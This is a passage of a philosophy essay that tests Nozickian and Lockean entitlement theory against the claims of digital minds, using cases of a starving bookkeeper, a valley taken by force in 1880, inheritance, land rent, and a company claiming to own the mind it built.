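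Nozick's footnote might therefore help Joan, but only if enough other people are starving too. One bookkeeper's death is not the kind of catastrophe he seems to have had in mind, though a hundred million deaths surely would be. It is strange that Joan's claim to food should get stronger as more people go hungry, since there are then more people to feed.

Taxes raised under this exception might also have to be paid back. Vallentyne distinguishes infringing a right (crossing the boundary it protects) from violating it (crossing that boundary without a conclusive justification). Even a justified infringement usually leaves a duty to apologise or compensate. The taxed owners might therefore have a claim against Joan for the cost of her meals, although she has nothing to pay with.

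An exception for catastrophes would not be limited to human beings. If a hundred million digital bookkeepers with the same moral status as Joan faced permanent deletion, their deaths would be a catastrophe too. Since copies are cheap to make, someone could deliberately cause such a catastrophe by creating enough copies with no money to run them.

### Locke on extreme want

Under Locke's theory, Joan has a right to what she needs to survive, even if owners are not generous. In the first of his two treatises, he argued that even if God had given Adam the whole world, Adam could not rightfully have used his property to starve other people into obeying him, because God had given the needy a right to the surplus of others. He wrote that charity gives a man a title to "so much out of another's plenty, as will keep him from extreme want", if he has no other means of subsistence.

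Joan has the title only if she is in extreme want and cannot support herself, and the owner has more than he needs. She can claim enough to survive, but not a share of his wealth for its own sake. Within those limits, the owner has no right to refuse. Locke wrote that an owner who uses a starving man's need to make him a vassal is like a robber who holds a dagger to his victim's throat and offers him death or slavery.

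We usually think of charity as something that people are free to withhold, and scholars disagree about whether Locke meant this title to be enforceable. The word "title" and the comparison with the robber suggest that he did. In 1697 he also drafted a proposal for reforming poor relief, under which the authorities would fine a parish if someone died there for want of the relief it owed him. (The same proposal would have had children whipped for begging.)

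The right to charity fits with Locke's reasons for allowing private property. In *Two Treatises of Government Book II*, Locke defended a man who gathers acorns from common land without asking everybody's permission. He argued that if people had needed the consent of all mankind, they would have starved in the middle of plenty. It would be odd to allow property because people would otherwise starve, and then enforce it against Joan when it is causing her to starve.

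### Whether the proviso requires a welfare state

Boaheng argues that Nozick's theory commits him to welfare programmes. The Lockean proviso limits what the owner of the last water hole may charge, and Boaheng thinks this is because the owner would otherwise become extremely rich while others became extremely poor. He concludes that the theory supports redistributive taxes, whatever Nozick intended.

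This is partly right. If property leaves Joan worse off than the proviso allows, the owners must compensate her, and no single owner is responsible for her situation. A tax on all of them is an obvious way to share the cost. Nozick could hardly call that tax forced labour, since it would only collect what the owners already owed.

But Boaheng explains the water hole differently from Nozick. Nozick did not object to a gap between rich and poor, however wide, as long as nobody fell below the unowned baseline. The proviso therefore supports a minimum, but not a general policy of reducing inequality.

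That minimum may be very low. Before farming, the world probably held only a few million people. If all land returned to common use tomorrow and everyone had to forage on it, most of today's eight billion people would starve, probably including Joan. On that comparison, the owners owe her nothing even if she is starving now. If we imagine instead that nobody had ever owned land, history would have been so different that Joan would not have been born. She gets something from the proviso only if we imagine her alone, or nearly alone, in a forest that nobody owns. Nozick gave no clear reason for choosing that comparison.

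### The dilemma

Suppose an entitlement theorist rejects the older digital bookkeeper's claim on the grounds that the owners acquired their land and hardware justly, that they promised the bookkeeper nothing, and that its need for electricity does not give it a right to theirs. The same reasons apply to Joan and her need for food, so if they justify refusing the digital mind, they also justify refusing her.

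If the theorist instead agrees to tax the owners to support Joan, then she accepts that a person can acquire something justly and still have to give part of it to a needy stranger. The digital mind is also a needy stranger, so the theorist can no longer say that the owners' titles are enough to reject its claim, though she may have some other reason to reject it.

Even on the comparison that suits Joan best, the proviso separates people who could have lived off the land from people who could not. The second group includes digital minds, the woman who needs insulin, and many people who are old, disabled or poor at foraging, so the proviso does not separate the two cases as she might hope.

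Joan might also be poor because of past theft or conquest, in which case she could have a claim to rectification. But suppose that nobody in her family ever lost anything unjustly, and that they all spent what they earned, as she did.

### Letting both go without

A right-libertarian who recognises no proviso can consistently accept that neither Joan nor the digital bookkeeper has a claim. This position treats the two equally, and it need not lead to mass starvation. If digital labour makes the world many times richer, as Shulman and Bostrom expect, a few generous owners could support everyone in Joan's position at little cost to themselves.

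Joan would still depend on finding such an owner, and he could set any terms he liked. Vallentyne points out that Nozick allowed people to sell themselves into slavery if they consented without force or fraud. An owner could therefore offer to feed Joan in return for owning her, and by Nozick's account of Z, the threat of starvation would not make her acceptance involuntary. Vallentyne himself argues that such a sale can be an important exercise of autonomy for someone desperate, such as a person who needs money for her family. Locke thought that an owner who made Joan this kind of offer would be acting as a robber does.

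This seems a very serious harm to accept in order to protect the owners' surplus. If digital labour made most human work worthless, people like Joan could include most of the poorer half of humanity, which now owns about 2 per cent of the wealth.

### A decent minimum for everyone

A more attractive response is to guarantee both of them enough to live on. Owners would keep everything else, and nobody would have a claim to an equal share. A historical theory can allow this if it treats the guarantee as a condition on ownership from the start, as Locke did. Joan then doesn't override anybody's title when she collects her £12,000, because no one ever had a title that excluded her.

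Nozick would object that a rule about need is a pattern, and that maintaining a pattern requires continual interference. Vallentyne replies that this depends on the pattern. A rule that everyone must have a subsistence income would not require frequent large adjustments in a moderately prosperous society where people started with just shares. This reply fits Joan's society less well, because that society would have to pay her every year. But an annual tax at a known rate interferes with owners much less than trying to keep everyone's wealth equal would. Owners also already rely on continual interference with other people, which stops Joan, for example, from taking bread from a supermarket.

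Supporting the digital bookkeeper would add little expense, since it needs much less than Joan. But if people made enough copies of it, human beings would depend more on limits on copying than on the owners' titles, which do not limit the number of claimants.

So the entitlement reply limits the claims of both Joan and the digital mind without defeating either. This is the best available position, because it doesn't require anyone to starve for the sake of someone else's surplus and it still gives considerable weight to how people came by their property. But an entitlement theorist who accepts it can no longer hold that a digital mind has no claim on the owners merely because the owners were there first.

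### An exception for human beings only

Many people would prefer to tax owners to support Joan but give the digital mind nothing. A farmer whose family bought his field honestly has an equally good title to it whether the state taxes him to feed Joan or to run the digital bookkeeper. Neither claimant has ever owned land, made a contract with the farmer or suffered a theft. If the tax is just in one case and unjust in the other, the difference must lie in what the claimants are or where they belong.

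Shulman and Bostrom consider several possible differences. Some contractarian theories, which derive justice from what people would agree to, might allow humans a large share if humans were much more powerful than digital minds. But Joan has hardly any power, so such a theory may do little for her. It would also disadvantage humans if digital minds became stronger.

A species or a community might instead be entitled to favour its own members, as states favour their own citizens. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar arguments to justify oppressing other human groups, and ask whether this one would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They add that appealing to community would not reliably exclude digital minds. The digital bookkeeper may have worked for years in Joan's office, and her colleagues may know it much better than they know a human stranger on the other side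 of the world.

Membership can create a historical claim. If Joan paid into a state insurance scheme for twenty years on the understanding that it would support her when she lost her job, she has a right to that support which a newcomer lacks. But the right comes from her contributions, so a digital mind that had paid in for twenty years would also have it, while a human school-leaver who had never paid in would not.

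Shulman and Bostrom think a special privilege for humans could be defensible as a practical compromise, given how unsure we are about morality and how much damage a conflict could do. They compare it with the protection that societies give to minorities who are expensive to support, including the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. That may be a good argument for looking after Joan, but it isn't an entitlement argument, because it doesn't depend on how anyone acquired their holdings.

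Suppose a hospital scans Joan's brain and runs a faithful emulation, which has all her memories and needs £100 a year to stay alive instead of £12,000. Her body dies in the process. If only biological human beings can claim support, the taxpayers owe nothing to the person who wakes up, although she owns no more than Joan did and needs far less money.

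## An inherited estate with an unjust past

The owners in the earlier cases acquired their property honestly, but many actual estates have a worse history. Suppose that in 1880 a rancher named Hale and his armed men drove twenty families out of a valley of 1,000 acres. In 1900 Hale sold the valley to a merchant named Price, who paid full market value out of her own savings and had never heard of the families. She left it to her son in 1940, and he left it to his daughter Ruth in 1990. Ruth lives there now and has never wronged anyone. A digital mind with no property and a bankrupt maker claims part of the valley, and Ruth answers that the land is hers.

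### Following the title back

To check Ruth's answer, an entitlement theorist works backwards from her. She got the valley under her father's will, and he got it under the will of his mother, Price, who had bought it from Hale. We can assume for now that a will can transfer property. Price and Hale both agreed to the sale freely, but a seller can pass on only the rights he has, and Hale had none because he had taken the valley by force. Price therefore got only a claim to a refund from Hale, and the two wills could pass on nothing more.

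Ruth can point out that she, her father and her grandmother all acted innocently. G. A. Cohen thought Nozick would have to accept that this is enough for ownership. In Cohen's example, a rolling pin rolls downhill from one kitchen into another, where a neighbour mistakes it for one he lost. Nobody has acted unjustly, so Cohen concluded that on Nozick's theory the neighbour now owns it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this reading, because a step can be free of injustice without making anyone an owner. Ruth's innocence is a good reason not to punish her, but it doesn't make the valley hers.

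Locke would have agreed that the families owned the valley if they farmed it, but he might not have if they only hunted there. Forrester, in the draft paper *Locke and George on Original Acquisition*, notes that Locke denied Native Americans had a right to land they did not improve by farming, and that he also worked for the English proprietors of Carolina, who wanted settlers for their land. On Locke's view, Hale might count as the valley's first owner, though he would still have wronged the families by driving them out at gunpoint, since they owned themselves. But people who live by hunting depend on land as much as farmers do, so it is hard to see why only ploughing should count. Suppose, then, that the families owned the valley.

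### What would have happened otherwise

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes rectification as an attempt to replace the holdings that a rights violation helped produce with those that would have arisen justly. Vallentyne instead reads Nozick as requiring the wrongdoer to compensate the victim for lost wellbeing. These two readings can require different remedies. An evicted family that moved to a city and grew rich may have lost no wellbeing overall, even though Hale still had its farm. Restoring the holding seems to fit Nozick's theory better, since the theory is about who owns what.

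Either way, we need to know what would have happened if Hale had stayed away. Nozick suggested using the best available estimate or, where several outcomes were possible, their expected value. Suppose that the valley's land, without its buildings, is now worth £8 million, and that historians agree on these odds:

| Without Hale's attack, the families would have | Probability | Value to their heirs today |
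|---|---|---|
| kept the valley | 50% | £8 million |
| sold it at a fair price and saved the money | 30% | £1 million |
| lost it to their creditors | 20% | £0 |

The expected value is £4.3 million. Ruth could pay that and keep the valley, but none of the three histories would have left the heirs with £4.3 million, and nobody can check the odds.

It is also unclear who has been harmed. If Hale had left the families alone, their children would probably have married other people and today's descendants would not exist, so they can hardly say that the attack left them worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes several ways round this problem. One relies on inheritance. The families' claim to their land passed to their children and then to later descendants, and an heir can hold such a claim even if she owes her existence to the theft. Another,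 which George Sher developed, relies on later wrongs. Suppose a girl is born to two of the evicted farmers in 1890 and grows up poor because Hale refuses to pay her parents what he owes them. She already exists when he refuses, so he can wrong her, whatever led to her birth.

Hale and the people he evicted are now dead. Garner observes in *A troubled inheritance* (2024) that this complicates the question of who owes what to whom, especially if we want to avoid punishing children for their parents' sins. An entitlement theorist can partly avoid the problem by treating Ruth as the holder of someone else's property. If you inherit a painting that your grandmother bought without knowing it was stolen, you can owe it to its owner without being guilty of anything.

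### Nozick's rule of thumb

Nobody could trace every title in a whole society this way, so Nozick considered a shortcut. Suppose that victims of injustice generally end up worse off than they would have been, that the poorest group is most likely to contain the victims of the worst injustices or their descendants, and that the people who owe them compensation are mostly among the better off. Then a society that knew little about its past might roughly correct past injustices by making its worst-off group as well off as possible.

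This rule is close to Rawls's difference principle, which Nozick spent much of the same chapter attacking. He offered the rule only as an example and said it might well be implausible. He thought introducing "socialism as the punishment for our sins" would go too far, but accepted that past injustices might be bad enough to require a more extensive state in the short run. He also wrote that nobody can use his theory to condemn a scheme of transfer payments in a particular society until someone works out what rectification requires there, unless rectification clearly could not justify the scheme.

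This is a large concession, because an owner who cites Nozick against a tax for the poor first has to show that the tax could not be compensation for past injustice, which would be very hard in most countries.

New minds weaken the case for the shortcut, however. Suppose the worst-off group contains 1,000 people, 600 of them descendants of victims. If the state divides a fund equally among the group, the descendants receive 60 per cent of it. If 9,000 penniless digital minds that nobody has wronged join the group, the descendants' share falls to 6 per cent. The rule would still help the poor, but it would no longer be a rough way of returning stolen wealth. To keep using it for rectification, the state would have to exclude digital minds that have no claim to redress. (Some might have claims of their own, if their makers wronged early AI systems.) To treat humans and digital minds alike,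 it would also have to exclude human immigrants whose families lost nothing in that country.

### Whether time can cure a bad title

In *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that circumstances can change after a historic injustice in such a way that justice later requires the situation the injustice produced. He developed this view by thinking about European settlement in countries such as New Zealand and Australia.

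Waldron's best-known example resembles Nozick's last water hole. Several groups live on a plain, each with its own water hole. Out of greed, group Q forces its way into group P's water hole and insists on sharing it, which is plainly unjust. Then a drought dries up every water hole except P's. Q's people would now die without that water, so they would have a right to share it even if they had never invaded. Q may therefore stay, and Waldron says the new circumstances have superseded the injustice.

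The same could be true of the valley. In 1880 the families could exclude Hale because he had plenty of land elsewhere. If Ruth and her neighbours now have nowhere else to live, justice might let them stay even though Hale had no right to come.

Waldron gives two other reasons for caution about returning land, summarised in the abstract in Turtle Talk's *Douglas Sanderson's "Against Supercession"* (2011). Nobody can verify what would have happened without the injustice, and entitlements fade as the basis for them erodes. A farm that was central to a family's life in 1880 may play no part in their descendants' lives, while Ruth has built her whole life around it. The obvious objection is that this argument rewards a thief who holds on for long enough. Sanderson's main complaint is that Waldron treats ongoing wrongs against Indigenous people as purely historic. If Ruth's government has refused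 the heirs a hearing every year since 1880, it can hardly appeal to the passing of time.

Supersession is also only a possibility. Christie, in *Supersession of Indigenous Understandings of Justice and Morals*, quotes Waldron's own warning that it does not always happen, and that whether it does depends on which changes matter morally and which have occurred. Patton, in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession*, argues that Waldron shows only that unjustly produced distributions can become just under limited conditions, and doubts that the colonisation of Australia meets them. In the valley, a shortage of land might justify letting Ruth stay on a farm of ordinary size, but it would hardly justify letting her keep all 1,000 acres while the heirs have none.

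In *Historical Rights and Fair Shares*, Simmons (2012) offers a limited defence of historical rights, partly because they capture what most people think about property before they study philosophy. He doubts that we are always ignorant of what would have happened without the injustice. We can be fairly sure, for example, that a Native American people would not have freely sold the land it needed to survive, because we know its earlier choices and how much its way of life depended on the land.

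Simmons also accepts that circumstances change what people may keep, but he thinks earlier holders' rights shrink rather than disappear. On his Lockean view, people may take only a fair share of land, so when more people need land, earlier holders must give up some of theirs. Suppose that the twenty families had 100 members in 1880 and that a fair share was then 10 acres each, which gave them the whole valley. Today they have 200 heirs, and a fair share has fallen to 3 acres. The heirs' claim has shrunk to 600 acres, but those acres must still be in this valley. If Hale's wrong had lapsed, the heirs could ask for no more than anyone else without land, perhaps 3 acres each somewhere else.

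This seems the better account. It explains why the heirs can ask for the hillside where their ancestors are buried and not just for something of equal price, and it still leaves 400 acres for Ruth and others. But it requires a stronger proviso than Nozick's, under which the families could have kept all 1,000 acres however many people arrived later, provided none of them fell below the baseline.

Waldron's argument is also risky for Ruth to use against the digital mind. If she says that population growth has superseded the families' title, she accepts that the arrival of new people can change who may hold what. The digital mind is a new person too, so its arrival could reduce what she may keep, just as the arrival of her grandmother's neighbours reduced what the families could keep.

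No one should be able to supersede a wrong by changing the circumstances on purpose. If Hale could have started up 10,000 digital minds in the valley in 1880, he might have argued within a week that their needs had superseded his wrong. The procreator-pays rule would block this argument, because Hale would have to provide for those minds from his own share before anyone could count their needs against the families' claims.

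### What a bad title is worth to a newcomer

Even if nothing has cured Ruth's title, the digital mind gains no claim to compensation. Nozick held that a wrongdoer owes compensation to his victim, and that the victim, or someone the victim authorises, is therefore the right person to exact it. Hale never took anything from the mind or from anyone who left it a claim. A human orphan from another continent would have no claim for the same reason, so the mind can't complain that it is treated worse than a human being.

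A digital mind could acquire such a claim, though, because inheritance does not have to follow biology. An heir might leave her share to a digital mind she regarded as her child, or the heirs might give part of their claim to a digital lawyer in return for its work on the case. On a historical theory, either mind would have as much right to the land as any great-grandchild of the families.

Ruth's title, though flawed, may still hold against people who have none. In 1722 an English court heard the case of a chimney sweep's boy who found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith to have it valued. The goldsmith's apprentice removed the stones and refused to give them back. The court held that the boy could keep the jewel against everyone except its true owner, so the goldsmith had to pay him. This rule makes sense because if anyone could take property held under a bad title, people would fight over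 it and the true owner would find it harder to recover. So Hale's theft doesn't entitle the digital mind to move into Ruth's barn.

But the mind might have a different kind of claim. If Locke was right that people in extreme want have a title to other people's surplus, the mind can claim enough to live on whether or not Ruth's title is good. The valley's history then affects who should support the mind. Ruth can't offer it 100 acres that belong to the heirs. The heirs should recover their land first, and the mind can then claim support from everyone who has a surplus, including the heirs.

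If the families left no heirs, nobody has a good title to the valley. A right-libertarian could say that the land became unowned and that Ruth, who already lived and worked there, became its first rightful owner. The digital mind would then be too late to claim it. A left-libertarian would reply that Ruth could keep the valley only if she compensated those with less than their share, including the mind.

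### Giving things away after death

So far we have assumed that a will can transfer title to property. A historical theory needs some such assumption, because the first owners of nearly everything are dead. Without it, a title ends with the first owner who dies still holding the property, which then becomes available to newcomers. (Locke's view that children have a title to part of their parents' goods covers some cases, but not those where an owner dies childless or leaves everything to a friend.) The heirs of the twenty families also need the assumption, at least if they say they inherited their claim.

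Steiner and Vallentyne deny that anyone has a right to make a bequest, strictly defined as a gift from a dead person. On the choice-protecting conception of rights, the dead have no rights because they can no longer choose. Steiner and Vallentyne think the interest-protecting conception leads to the same result because, in their view, only beings with the potential for experience have interests that matter to justice. Whatever a person still owns when she dies is therefore abandoned and joins the common stock of natural resources.

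They also note that libertarians, oddly, have usually denied rights to people who do not exist yet but affirmed them for the dead. On this view, Price can decide who may use the valley long after 1940, but a digital mind due to start up tomorrow has no rights today.

An owner can avoid this problem by arranging the transfer while she is alive, which Steiner and Vallentyne call a quasi-bequest. In 1935, for example, Price could have given her son a right to the valley that would take effect when she died, if he was still alive. She could not then have sold the valley or changed her mind. An ordinary will leaves an owner free to do both, so she keeps all her rights until she dies, and after that she has none to transfer.

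Steiner and Vallentyne accept that this makes little practical difference, since nearly everyone could switch to quasi-bequests. That is true of future wills, but people in the past mostly wrote ordinary wills, because nobody had told them they needed anything else. If we applied the argument to every death since 1880, a huge amount of inherited property would turn out to have been abandoned, and Ruth's would be only one of millions of bad titles. A defender of existing owners could reasonably answer that people relied on the law as it stood, but this answer appeals to settled expectations, which a slave owner's heirs also had.

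Suppose Price fully owned the valley and signed it over to her son during her lifetime. Her right to give it away would not settle whether he could acquire it, just as nobody can make a mosquito the owner of a house. Steiner and Vallentyne point out that self-ownership doesn't imply an unlimited power to receive gifts, so a libertarian may restrict that power. They consider applying their equal share rule to transfers as well as to unowned resources.

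The rule's effect depends on what counts as an opportunity. If only natural resources count, the rule restricts no gifts, because a person who had her fair share of nature before somebody else's gift still has it afterwards. If buildings and machines count too, the rule can restrict gifts a great deal. Steiner and Vallentyne imagine a child called Silver Spoon, who is the only person to start life with such gifts. She may keep them only to the extent that other people get some as well. They would enforce this with a tax. The rate would normally be below 100 per cent, because people who could pass nothing on would have less reason to build anything worth giving. A digital mind that starts life with nothing would be an obvious beneficiary. But Steiner and Vallentyne do not decide which version of the rule is right.

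Nozick later proposed a limit on inheritance in *The Examined Life*. He wrote that leaving things to people we love expresses and strengthens our bond with them, but he was less happy about wealth that keeps passing down to people its original earner never knew. He suggested a tax that would subtract what a person had inherited from what she could leave to others, so that people could pass on only what they had added themselves.

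If Price's title had been good, this rule would have let her leave the valley to her son, because she bought it with her own savings. It would not have let him leave all of it to Ruth. Suppose the land was worth £1 million when he inherited it and £5 million when he died, both in today's money. He could have left her £4 million, and the state would have taken the rest. The rule would have broken up the estate without anyone having to know what Hale did. But it would also have credited Ruth's father with a £4 million increase that he might have done nothing to cause.

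### Who makes land valuable

Henry George, a nineteenth-century American writer on economics, thought that no landowner deserves credit for an increase in the value of bare land. In *Progress and Poverty* (1879), he argued that people own what they make, and that landowners do not make this value. He wanted governments to tax it, but not buildings or other improvements.

Forrester explains the economics with two kinds of land. The same amount of work produces 10 units of food on good land and 5 on poor land. Nobody will pay rent for good land while some of it is still free. Once people have claimed all the good land, a worker can either produce 5 units on free poor land or rent good land, produce 10, and keep what is left after rent. She will pay up to 5 units in rent. The landlord can collect those 5 units because good land has become scarce, even though his land is no more fertile than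 before.

City land shows the effect most clearly. Forrester conservatively estimates that $3,000 of the $5,000 monthly rent on a Manhattan apartment pays for the land. Tenants pay this much because of the jobs, shops, theatres and people nearby, hardly any of which the landlord supplied. Forrester concludes that the landlord is entitled to the value of the building and the community to the value of the land.

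Nozick dismissed such views in one sentence, on the grounds that nobody had devised a workable scheme for giving people only the value they add, and that any such scheme would fall to the same kinds of objection as George's theory. Vallentyne replies that there is no difficulty in principle. Owners could pay rent only on the land's unimproved value. At 3 per cent a year, Ruth would pay £240,000 for land worth £8 million, and would keep the full value of her house, barns and drains. If she couldn't pay, Forrester would let the community take a lien on these improvements before evicting her. If they were worth £2 million, she could stay for a little over eight years, ignoring interest.

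Forrester also uses Nozick's argument about forced labour against landlords. If a tax that takes the earnings from 5 hours of a 40-hour week makes the state a one-eighth owner of the worker, then a landlord who takes the same amount in land rent owns an eighth of his tenant. A tenant can choose another landlord, but if they all charge for land, she still has to pay one of them. A defender of Nozick can answer that the landlord owns the land and the state does not own the wages. But that answer depends on the landlord's title to the land, which George disputed.

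This argument would give the digital mind a claim on Ruth even if her family had acquired the valley honestly. A separate question is whether the mind helped make the land valuable. Suppose a town beside the valley has a data centre where thousands of digital minds work as engineers and doctors. People move there to use their services, and Ruth's land rises in value. If the town's human residents are counted as having helped create that value, the digital ones should be too. A mind that started up this morning, like a newborn baby, has not yet contributed anything.

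Followers of George need to decide why people have a claim to the land's value. If people have a claim because they helped to produce that value, an established digital surgeon should get far more than a newborn child, and a severely disabled person might get nothing. It is also doubtful that helping to produce the value creates a claim at all. If your garden raises the price of my house, you can't bill me for the increase, just as Nozick's book-thrower can't bill me for the books. And part of the value comes from scarcity, which nobody produces. If 1,000 penniless digital minds need Ruth's valley for solar panels and the state gives them money to bid for it, the rent will rise before any of them has worked.

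George had a better basis for the claim. He also held that everyone has an equal right to use land because everyone has an equal right to be in the world. On this view, Ruth owes rent because she keeps other people off land that nobody made. The baby, the disabled person and the new digital mind can all claim an equal share of that rent, whether or not they have contributed anything. A right-libertarian who thinks that land starts out unowned will reject this premise, and evidence about how cities grow would not change her mind.

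As with an equal stipend, each digital mind claiming a share of the rent would reduce everyone else's payment unless its arrival raised the total rent by at least its own share. A busy digital surgeon might easily do that, but idle copies that use little land or power probably would not.

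## A mind claimed by its maker

In every case so far, the digital mind asking for land, rent or electricity belonged to itself. Now suppose that a company called Farrow builds a digital mind called Moss and claims to own it. Farrow paid the engineers, bought the servers, and produced or bought all the data. A potter who digs clay from her own garden owns the pot she makes, and Farrow claims Moss on the same grounds.

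If Farrow is right, Moss has no claim against anybody. It could not own anything, because whatever it received would belong to Farrow, much as a calf belongs to whoever owns the cow. Entitlement theorists can't dismiss this claim, since Nozick himself observed that Locke's theory of property seems to give people ownership of what they make.

### Okin's argument against Nozick

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin turned this idea against Nozick in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989). Her argument, which Andersson examines in detail, is roughly as follows.

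1. Each person owns herself, and therefore her talents and her labour.
2. Someone who makes a thing by her own labour, from materials she owns, owns that thing.
3. A woman makes a baby from a sperm, which a man gives or sells her, and from her own body and the food she eats.
4. So she owns the baby.
5. Every human being came into the world as a baby that some woman made.
6. So everyone starts life as somebody else's property, and nobody starts as a self-owner.

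Okin considered the conclusion that mothers own their children absurd. She thought it showed that Nozick's theory contradicts itself, because the theory starts from self-ownership and ends by denying it.

Andersson thinks Okin's argument shows that Nozick's theory has a repugnant result, not that it contradicts itself. She reads Okin as saying that the mother's ownership lasts only until the child can run its own life. Nozick ties rights to that same ability, so he could consistently hold that adults own themselves and that small children belong to their mothers.

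She then strengthens the argument by adding that fathers usually help to make children too, so both parents would be owners. Their ownership also need not end when the child grows up, since an employer who owns what his workers make does not lose it when it becomes more useful. On this version, no human being has ever owned herself. My parents would own me, their parents would own them, and the chain of owners would run back to the first human beings. This resembles Filmer's picture of a world that belonged to Adam.

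Farrow cannot accept this stronger version without giving up its claim to Moss. If the company's founders and engineers belong to their parents, they never owned the labour they put into Moss, and so could not pass ownership to Farrow. The company therefore needs a reason why the rule that makers own what they make does not apply to human beings.

### Locke's appeal to God

Locke's reason was that God makes people. He agreed that makers own what they make, and concluded that human beings are God's property, which is why they may not destroy themselves or one another. Parents do not count as makers because, as Andersson reports, Locke thought a maker must understand and control every part of the process. A father who cannot list the parts of his child's body, let alone explain how they work, has not made the child in this sense. (Locke added that if begetting did give anyone a title, the mother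 would have at least an equal share, because she feeds the child from her own body.)

*A Critique of Nozick's Comments on Parental Obligations and Children's Rights* quotes Nozick's remark in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that Locke does not say children's nature prevents their parents from owning them "even if these make them". Locke says only that the parents aren't the makers. On his view, a person can therefore be the property of whoever made her.

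The concession did no harm while God was the only plausible maker of minds. Locke even wrote that anyone who could make the parts of a living creature, put them together and give it a soul might have some claim to destroy his own work. He thought it outrageous for human beings to say they had such powers, but Farrow's engineers may come closer to having them than any parent has.

A follower of Locke could answer that Moss ultimately belongs to God too, because God made the engineers and the sand from which they made the chips. But Locke thought God also made the clay, and he still let the potter own the pot. The follower would need a further reason to treat Moss differently, and the obvious one is that Moss is a person.

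### Whether parents make their children

Hicks (2015), in *On Okin's critique of libertarianism*, identifies and argues against two common objections to Okin in the philosophical literature: that mothers do not make their children, and that the rule about acquiring things by labour has an exception for persons.

Without God, the claim that mothers do not make children has to rest on what making involves. Andersson agrees that pregnancy hardly counts as labour, since it requires no action from the mother, but she thinks deliberate conception does count. She adapts Simmons's idea that mixing one's labour with a thing means imposing a plan on it through physical work. This idea also addresses Nozick's puzzle about why a man who pours his can of tomato juice into the sea loses the juice and doesn't gain the sea. Presumably the pouring doesn't carry out any plan he has for the sea, whereas a couple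 trying for a baby do carry out a plan.

Locke's stricter test would exclude parents, but it would also exclude farmers, who start wheat and calves growing without controlling most of what happens next. Andersson concludes that we should accept that parents produce their children and look for another reason why they don't own them.

Locke's test has the strange result that ownership of a digital mind depends on how fully its makers designed and understood it. Developers do not write a neural network's abilities line by line. They choose a structure and some data, and a training process then adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the network performs well. Researchers have only begun to work out what the numbers do. If Farrow built Moss this way, it made Moss roughly in the sense that a farmer makes a calf, and on Locke's test it doesn't own Moss. But if engineers later learned to design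 such a mind part by part, and understood all of it, they would own the result, which means Moss would be free only because its makers didn't know how to do this.

Suppose a laboratory writes a human genome letter by letter, understands what every gene does, and grows the baby in an artificial womb. Hardly anyone would say that the laboratory owns this baby, any more than ordinary parents own theirs. If the laboratory doesn't own her, the reason cannot be that nobody understood how to make her.

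An unplanned pregnancy is an easier case. Andersson holds that parents who conceive by accident have not imposed a plan on anything, so they produce nothing in the sense that matters for ownership. By the same reasoning, if Farrow had set out to write accounting software and found that it had created a person, Farrow's claim to that person would be weaker. But this argument would not help a mind that a company created on purpose.

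### An exception for persons

Simmons, whom Andersson quotes, holds that labour cannot create property in a being that already owns itself. However hard they worked, a surgeon does not own the accident victim he saved, a slaver does not own the people he caught, and a parent does not own the child he raised.

This exception need not be arbitrary, because original acquisition applies only to things that nobody owns. If people start life with rights over themselves, as Vallentyne reads Nozick, they are never unowned, so nobody else can claim them in this way.

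The exception also covers Moss, if Moss is a person. Farrow might object that Simmons wrote of beings "born to natural freedom", and Moss was never born. But Adam wasn't born either, and Locke did not conclude that Adam was a slave. Farrow might also argue that Moss has no complaint, because the company would never have created a mind it couldn't own, and a life as property is better than no life. Nozick answers this when he says that existing people have claims even against those who created them in order to violate those claims.

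How much the exception protects depends on who counts as a person. The table assumes that both digital minds have the abilities of a competent adult.

| Rule | Newborn child | Child with a fully designed genome | Trained digital mind | Fully designed digital mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makers own whatever they make | Property | Property | Property | Property |
| Makers own only what they understand and control | Free | Property | Free | Property |
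| Nobody can own a being that is able to run its own life | Property | Property | Free | Free |
| Nobody can own a being that is able to run its own life or has the potential to | Free | Free | Free | Free |

If the exception covers only beings that can already run their own lives, Moss is free and a newborn baby isn't. Farrow could deny Moss its freedom by dropping the exception, but then nothing would protect the baby or Farrow's founders.

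Andersson protects the baby by appealing to its potential, and she accepts that a computer could have such potential too. Dean Stretton gives the example of a machine with built-in instructions that will make it self-aware if people supply it with materials and leave it alone. Andersson sees no reason to deny that such a machine has rights, though she confines her own argument to organisms.

An untrained network differs from Stretton's machine because nothing inside it determines what it will become. Depending on its training, the same network could become a chess player, a weather forecaster or Moss. A paused mind has a better claim to rights. Andersson argues that sleeping adults keep their rights because of their potential. Michael Tooley preferred the explanation that, before they fell asleep, they wanted to go on living. On either view, if Farrow pauses Moss on Friday, Moss keeps its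 rights over the weekend. A finished mind that nobody has ever run would have rights only on Andersson's view.

### Okin's dilemma

Hicks also replies to anyone who relies on the exception for persons. He argues that a libertarian can escape Okin's conclusion only by requiring an involuntary transfer of property, which many libertarians find just as hard to accept. He calls this Okin's dilemma.

Farrow's case shows how the dilemma might arise. In March, Moss is a half-trained network that can't choose anything, and Farrow owns Moss the way it owns its desks. By June, further training has produced a person. If Moss now owns itself, Farrow has lost a valuable asset that it never sold or gave away.

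One answer is that Farrow's property stopped existing rather than passing to Moss. This works quite well for human beings. Andersson cites an argument by Jim Stone that a child was never an egg or a sperm. The egg and the sperm cannot both be the child, because they would then be the same thing, and neither alone can be the child, because either could have combined with a different partner. So the parents may have owned an egg and a sperm, but they never owned anything that was the child. This answer is harder to apply to Moss, because the March and June networks sit on the same servers and may differ only in the values of some numbers.

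A better answer follows Nozick, who holds that the owner of an island never had a right to turn away a castaway. Similarly, a title to a network might never have included a right over any person the network became. In that case, Farrow loses no right in June that it had in March. Owners never agreed to this condition on ownership, but an entitlement theorist who accepts the Lockean proviso already accepts one condition of that kind.

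A child who leaves home takes her body with her, but Moss runs on Farrow's servers. If the servers are Moss's body, then self-ownership gives Moss expensive equipment, and Farrow does suffer an involuntary transfer. It seems more reasonable to say that Moss owns its program and memories, and that Farrow keeps the hardware. Moss is then free but has nowhere to run, so its freedom is worth little unless Farrow owes it support as its creator.

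### Custody without ownership

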